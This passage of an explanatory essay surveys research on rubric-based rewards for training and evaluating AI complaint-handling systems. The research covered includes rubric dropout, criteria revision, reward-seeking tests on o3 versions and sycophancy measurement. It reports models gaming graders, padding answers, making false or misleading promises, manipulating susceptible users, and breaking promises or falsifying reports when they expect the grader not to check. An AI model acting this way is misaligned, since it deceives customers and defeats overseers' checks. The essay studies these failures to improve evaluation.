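Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability one half, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal from the answer that depends on a single criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

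A stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, also scored the models' answers. In ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters gained 1.7 to 5.3 points at whichever drop rate worked better for them. Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none.

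Dropout takes about one line of code and no extra calls to the judge, but it only slows the decline in score. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training. The peaks were nearly the same, so a developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would have got a better model than one who used dropout and trained to the end. Dropout is most useful to someone who can't tell when to stop, and the warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues found might help identify that point.

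Randomly dropping constraints during training is a poor fit for a hybrid reward, which has few of them. If the judge ignores manipulation in half of the training steps, a penalty weight of 0.30 acts on average like 0.15, but deterring the false promise in the late-delivery example takes more than 0.20. A designer could randomly drop items from a long list of courtesy criteria and always keep the rules on manipulation and capitulation.

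### Criteria that change during training

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) focuses on answers that get credit for things they do not contain. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

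One test of how common this is used 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for some criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted everything the criterion required from each answer. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%.

One method gives each criterion three scores and counts only the lowest: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. At intervals during training, it also rewrites vague criteria in response to the policy's latest answers and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails. It accepts a new wording only if the wording keeps the original meaning and makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on other answers. In one run, it revised 45% of the criteria.

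MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by between 6.0 and 20.4 points for three models compared with basic training on fixed criteria. Simpler methods achieved much of that gain. For the two Qwen models, the best alternative training algorithm came within 1.8 and 0.2 points of MetaRubric, and one alternative slightly beat it on a harder medical test. Each figure comes from a single training run.

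The revisions seem to help, since freezing the criteria and weights lowered the score on the harder test by 3.17 points. But when Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the final list of criteria, it scored only 9.04, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 10.56 for basic training on the original list. A list that suits a model late in training may not suit one at the start, so a company would need to repeat the reference panel and the reviewing for every new training run instead of reusing a finished list.

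In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for loopholes before training instead. One model writes a flawed answer that still meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A second model confirms the flaw, and a third revises the criteria to catch it, for up to seven rounds. The revised criteria picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for criteria that a model wrote in one attempt. In training, they gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. For complaints, a model writing flawed answers might well come up with the remark about managers who often phone, but it is less likely to anticipate every loophole that a policy will find over thousands of conversations with a simulated customer.

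### From medical questions to angry customers

These tests mostly concern question answering, where a model writes one reply and the whole reward comes from a list of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested single replies to chat requests and found much less damage. Using the sum of the criteria as the reward lowered appropriateness by 7.1 points, compared with 28.9 in medicine, and judges not given the criteria preferred the trained model. Appropriateness rose in writing tasks.

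Padding is probably a smaller problem in complaint handling. An angry customer who gets a page of advice, or the same sympathetic phrase for the third time, is likely to become angrier. If the simulated customer reacts this way, the outcome score will be lower for replies that satisfy a rule but irritate the customer, a check that the medical runs lacked.

But the outcome score doesn't discourage gaming that pleases the customer. The remark about managers passes a rule against false statements and also calms the customer, so it scores well on both parts of the reward. Bad answers in the medical runs gained only from flaws in the criteria and the judge, but under a hybrid reward they can also gain from the customer's mood, so I expect misleading reassurance to be harder to remove than padding. No published run seems to have tested this.

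Longer conversations also make strict grouping harder. A model that follows a rule in 95% of its replies will follow it in all ten replies of a conversation only about 60% of the time. A group that requires perfect conduct throughout would often give the policy no reward for a mostly good conversation.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A policy may also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. This is difficult to detect, because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained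 one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, which it needs to finish its coding task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

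These versions had no safety training, so the result does not show that released models behave this way, and the trend appeared on only some of the tasks. The documents may also have made promise-keeping more prominent, which would explain why both copies of the early version broke fewer promises after reading them. Still, the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected to score well. A complaints model like this could follow every rule while it expected a judge to check for lies, then start making false promises once it expected only satisfaction to count.

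Penalising the bad behaviour may not remove the habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) states that such training may only update the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Varied training may encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, so all of them reinforce it, while only complaints to one company reinforce a trick for getting past that company's refund rule. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could also win even if it was very rare at the start,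 provided that the training was varied enough.

A trait can also spread without being directly rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer. If a policy's warmest replies also tend to be its most flattering, rewarding warmth could make flattery more common in the same way.

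This is a problem for designers because varied partners and changing criteria also reduce narrower kinds of gaming. A policy scored on a different selection of criteria at each step can't rely on one trick, but it can still benefit from guessing what judges generally like. It is not yet known whether Rubric Dropout makes models more attentive to their grader, but the method Højmark and colleagues used could probably be used to find out.

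### Whether the gaming only moves

One objection to constraints is that they only move the gaming elsewhere. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false claims about bookings, their model began talking users out of the trip. Li and Shi warn that a learned judge becomes the next target for gaming. In the medical runs, a stronger judge removed most of the judging errors, but faults in the criteria remained.

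Better constraints appear to reduce the total damage from gaming, not just move it. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both subjects, as measured by judges who never saw the criteria. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Both results compare better constraints with worse ones, because neither study had a separate outcome reward to train on without any constraints.

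Constraints are also likely to reduce what a policy can gain by gaming them. When a rule catches false promises, a policy may switch to statements that are true but misleading. If those statements had been as effective and as easy to find, the policy would have had little reason to prefer false promises before the rule. The rule therefore usually lowers what the policy can gain by misleading people, though not necessarily to zero.

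The conduct that replaces a violation earns less reward, but it can harm the customer as much or more. An explicit list of rules makes some gaming easier to see because a second judge can check each verdict, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues found the unearned credit. But the list by definition doesn't mention the conduct that replaces a violation, so this check can miss it.

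## Using the two criteria to evaluate a system

A training method has to reduce each conversation to one signal to determine which replies to make more likely, but someone comparing finished systems can report the counterpart's outcome and the violations separately.

Suppose a delivery company tests two systems on the same complaints. It computes a composite score by taking average satisfaction, from 0 to 1, and subtracting half of each violation rate. These numbers are invented:

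| System | Satisfaction | Manipulation | Capitulation | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 1% | 3% | 0.68 |
| Q | 0.78 | 12% | 8% | 0.68 |

Over 10,000 complaints, P would manipulate 100 customers and Q would manipulate 1,200, but the composite doesn't show this. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, proves that every weighted average has this problem. If honesty gets 20% of the weight, a system that scores 0 on honesty and 1 on everything else averages 0.80 and beats a system that scores 0.79 on everything.

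Different weights would separate P from Q, but the ranking would then depend on the weights. *aiXamine* (2026) tested this dependence by ranking AI models under six sets of priorities and 10,000 random sets of weights. The models stayed in the same broad tiers, but their order within a tier changed.

Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, report separate results for complaint handling. They built 2,500 scenarios from real complaints on the social network X. A simulated customer reveals the details gradually, depending on how the agent replies, and finally accepts a resolution or gives up. A judge rates the agent's manner, its process and the fairness of the remedy from 1 to 5. These are some of the results for retail complaints:

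| Agent | Customers who agreed | Average rating | Average discretionary compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 3.73 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 3.30 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1% | 3.68 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.0% | 2.67 | 11.0 |

Qwen3-32B beats DeepSeek-V4-Pro on agreement, but it gave away 63% more, and the judge thought it handled the complaints worse. Paying little doesn't prove quality either, since Llama paid the least and got the lowest rating of the four. None of the columns measures honesty, so an agent that falsely promised a call from a manager might do well on all of them.

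### Calmer users, unmeasured conduct

Sun and colleagues tested conduct rules but measured only the user's side of the result. They took the rules from Nonviolent Communication, a method of resolving conflict in which people describe events without judging them and attend to feelings and needs. They added the rules to the assistant's instructions without training the model. The assistant was to stick to observable facts, acknowledge feelings without endorsing blame, avoid guessing at motives, avoid calling people right or wrong, and ask questions before giving advice.

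In each conversation, a simulated user complained to the assistant about somebody else, such as a partner or a colleague. Three small models took turns as the assistant. Three models of different sizes played the user, because the researchers had noticed that larger models held on to their grievance more stubbornly. Each pairing went through 500 five-turn episodes with ordinary instructions and 500 with the rules. A judge, DeepSeek-V3, then gave each episode a conflict trajectory score:

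- −2: the user became hostile or refused to communicate
- −1: the user became more defensive or frustrated
- 0: the user kept repeating the grievance
- +1: the user acknowledged another perspective
- +2: the user began solving the problem or regained their composure

The average score rose in all nine pairings. With the most resistant user, the results were:

| Assistant | Average score, ordinary → with rules | Episodes that escalated |
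|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.53 → −0.35 | 64.4% → 56.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.69 → −0.48 | 70.0% → 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | −1.15 → −0.93 | 83.8% → 76.4% |

The rules helped, but most of these users still ended up angrier than they began. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a second judge, the drop for Mistral was somewhat larger, from 85.6% to 74.0%. With the moderately resistant user, Mistral's escalation rate fell only from 18.4% to 17.6%, which could easily be chance.

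In the researchers' showcase episode, the ordinary assistant's user threatened "consequences". The transcripts they published for that scenario show a smaller difference between the two assistants than the reported scores of −1 and +2 suggest. A manager is furious about an employee's missed deadline. With the ordinary assistant, the manager rejects one suggestion as too scripted and ends up worried that the employee won't take responsibility. With the instructed assistant, the manager plans a calm conversation but still worries, and asks how to make the employee understand the consequences.

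Sun and colleagues do not report whether the assistants followed the rules. Their appendix includes instructions for a judge to look for five kinds of bad conduct, such as endorsing humiliation or asserting bad motives without evidence, but the paper does not give the judge's results. Users may have calmed down because the assistant obeyed the rules, or only because it sounded gentler.

They also didn't check whether the assistant calmed the manager by giving in. Agreeing that the employee was useless might well soothe the manager, which would raise the score. The rules forbid that kind of agreement, but they also exclude judging who is right from the assistant's role. If the manager had set an impossible deadline, an assistant that followed the rules perfectly might never say whose fault the delay was.

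### What a helpfulness rating misses

Asking people whether a reply was helpful doesn't solve this problem. For *When Support Escalates Distress* (2026), later retitled *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues collected about 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Judge models scored how far each reply soothed the person, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the person's interpretation and blame.

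Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend also endorsed more than the default, by 0.21 standard deviations, while the therapist endorsed less, by 0.10. The researchers then asked 94 adults to rate the helpfulness of replies to 30 of the posts on a scale from 0 to 4, without telling them which role had produced each reply. The friend scored 2.87 and the therapist 2.78, a difference too small to matter.

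Asking these raters to look for endorsement helped only partly. Two clinically trained annotators had agreed on 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could be from about 42% to 75%. The concept is also hard to apply, since the two annotators agreed much less about endorsement than about soothing.

People sometimes deserve endorsement, and the study did not establish which posters were in the right. The raters were reading about strangers' problems. Even so, a company relying on helpfulness ratings would have seen almost no difference between two styles that treat a person's account quite differently.

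A model's conduct can be an equally poor guide to its effect on people. In the political conversations in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Both versions were more persuasive than information cards, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. An evaluator who measured only persuasion would have missed the extra manipulation. Counting only cues would have wrongly suggested that the manipulation made the model more persuasive.

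### How much depends on the simulated person

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the choice of simulated user affected escalation rates far more than the rules did. Under ordinary instructions, Mistral's escalation rate was 3.8% with the least resistant user and 83.8% with the most resistant. The rules never changed an assistant's rate by more than 12 percentage points, whichever judge scored the episodes. A claim that a system calms a certain share of angry people therefore means little without evidence that the simulated people resemble real ones.

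*DeEscalWild* (Hasan, Charu and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison with real conflict. The team transcribed 1,500 encounters between police and civilians from online videos, averaging about 18 minutes and 190 turns, to train small models to play the civilian in practice sessions for officers. Before training, these models sounded like polite assistants. When ordered out of a car, one replied, "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request." After training on the transcripts, the same model refused in slang and demanded to know why the officer had stopped it. Two specialists in de-escalation and crisis work rated that model's realism at 2.29 out of 5 before training and 4.28 after.

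The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the officer against each simulated civilian. The conversations scored 56.8 out of 100 for de-escalation with the untrained civilian model and 76.8 with the trained one. The officer was the same both times, so attributing the whole score to the officer would be a serious mistake. The trained civilian was more realistic but also easier to calm, perhaps because it reacted to what the officer did. Unrealistic simulations therefore don't always inflate the score of the system being tested.

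Police videos posted online are probably more dramatic than most encounters, and a traffic stop differs from a complaint about dinner, but there is similar evidence from customer service. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that simulated users gave more positive feedback than 451 real participants. An evaluator should at least test every system against the same several simulated users and check some of the results with people.

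### A design that would catch more failures

The following design is a synthesis. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

The evaluation starts with pairs of complaints that differ only in whether the customer's demand is justified. In both versions, a furious customer sends the same message demanding the full price of dinner. In one, the order record shows that the food never arrived, and the terms promise a full refund. In the other, the food came an hour late, and the terms promise only the delivery fee. Because the messages are identical, only the facts can justify different responses. The pair catches both a system that refunds everyone and one that refuses everyone. A system that refuses everyone would get a perfect score on a test made up only of unjustified demands.

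There is a precedent for this in moral judgement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts released with the benchmark *ELEPHANT* (2025). Each pair describes one conflict from both sides. A model fails if it absolves both tellers, which requires inconsistent moral judgements, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out. A model that blamed both tellers would pass, so an evaluator should report both how often a system supports people who are right and how often it supports people who are wrong. Logs of real conversations don't come in pairs, so an evaluator could instead label each of the user's claims as valid or not, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) does.

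Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, suggest two additions. They score yielding and warmth separately, because a model that stopped yielding by turning cold would otherwise appear to have improved. Separate scores would detect the cold recital of the refund clause. They also check whether a model holds its position when a user merely insists but revises it when the user brings evidence. In a complaint, the customer could produce a photo of the spoiled food halfway through, which would reveal whether the system is simply stubborn. Under sustained pressure, the eight models they tested either yielded or, when instructed to put accuracy first, became cold.

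The second part of the design is to measure the outcome again later. A follow-up the next day would catch the false promise of a call. In a simulation, the evaluator could tell the simulated customer that nobody phoned and then ask for a new rating. With real people, a later measurement can also pick up effects on the rest of their lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In a three-week study of 1,364 people reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), users of a sycophantic AI preferred advice from friends and family over advice from AI less strongly than users of a neutral AI did. The difference was modest, 0.37 points on a 7-point scale,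 but it lasted throughout the study.

Third, the evaluator should report violations by type of user. This would catch a system that manipulates only the people who respond to it, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. A random test of 500 conversations would include about ten of them, and even ten clean conversations would prove little. If an evaluator observes no violations in n independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is:

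U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten clean conversations, U is 26%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 300 clean conversations with susceptible users, so the evaluator has to include many more susceptible users than a random sample would. The evaluator should also group users by dialect, since Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

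Fourth, the evaluator should use judges and rules that played no part in training, to catch a policy that has learned the training judge's mistakes or satisfies only the wording of the old rules. One outside benchmark isn't enough, since several standard tests missed the rise in endorsement that Zhang and colleagues found. Two sycophancy benchmarks have ranked the same models in opposite orders, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. The new rules also lose their value if developers keep tuning against them. A company that tests fifty versions and releases the top scorer is selecting for whatever the judge misses, much as training does.

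Finally, people should read a sample of the conversations. They might catch conduct that no rule covers, such as talking a customer out of a trip to avoid admitting that the booking failed. The readers need some training, given how much endorsement the lay raters missed. They also need the company's records, because a conversation doesn't show whether anyone can keep a promise to report a problem. Part of the sample should be random, because if a judge chose all of the conversations, readers would never see the ones it had wrongly passed.

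### Who decides when the scores conflict

A manager might object that separate scores don't settle which system to deploy when P has fewer violations and Q has happier customers. If the company chooses by instinct after seeing the results, it still weighs the criteria against each other, but nobody can inspect how.

The company can avoid much of this by setting minimum standards before the test. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sets a maximum rate for each serious error and rejects any system that might exceed one, however good its average. It compares averages only among the systems that pass. Suppose the delivery company allows manipulation in at most 2% of conversations and capitulation in at most 5%. Q exceeds both limits, so the company rejects it even though its customers are happier.

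Whether P passes depends on the size of the test, because the limit applies to the highest plausible rate of manipulation, given the evidence. With one manipulative conversation in 100, the highest plausible rate is about 4.7%, which is too high. With ten in 1,000, the observed rate is the same, but the highest plausible rate is about 1.7%, so P passes. If no system passes, the company should not deploy any of them unsupervised, and it must not relax the limits after seeing the results.

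OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows why the order matters. The company had not set a standard for sycophancy in advance, and it let favourable user ratings outweigh its expert testers' doubts. It has since committed to treating problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good.

Minimum standards still require a value judgement, because somebody has to decide that 2% is acceptable and 3% is not. A company that sets its own limits may set lenient ones. But it has to choose them before it knows which system will benefit, and if it publishes the limits, outsiders can dispute them.
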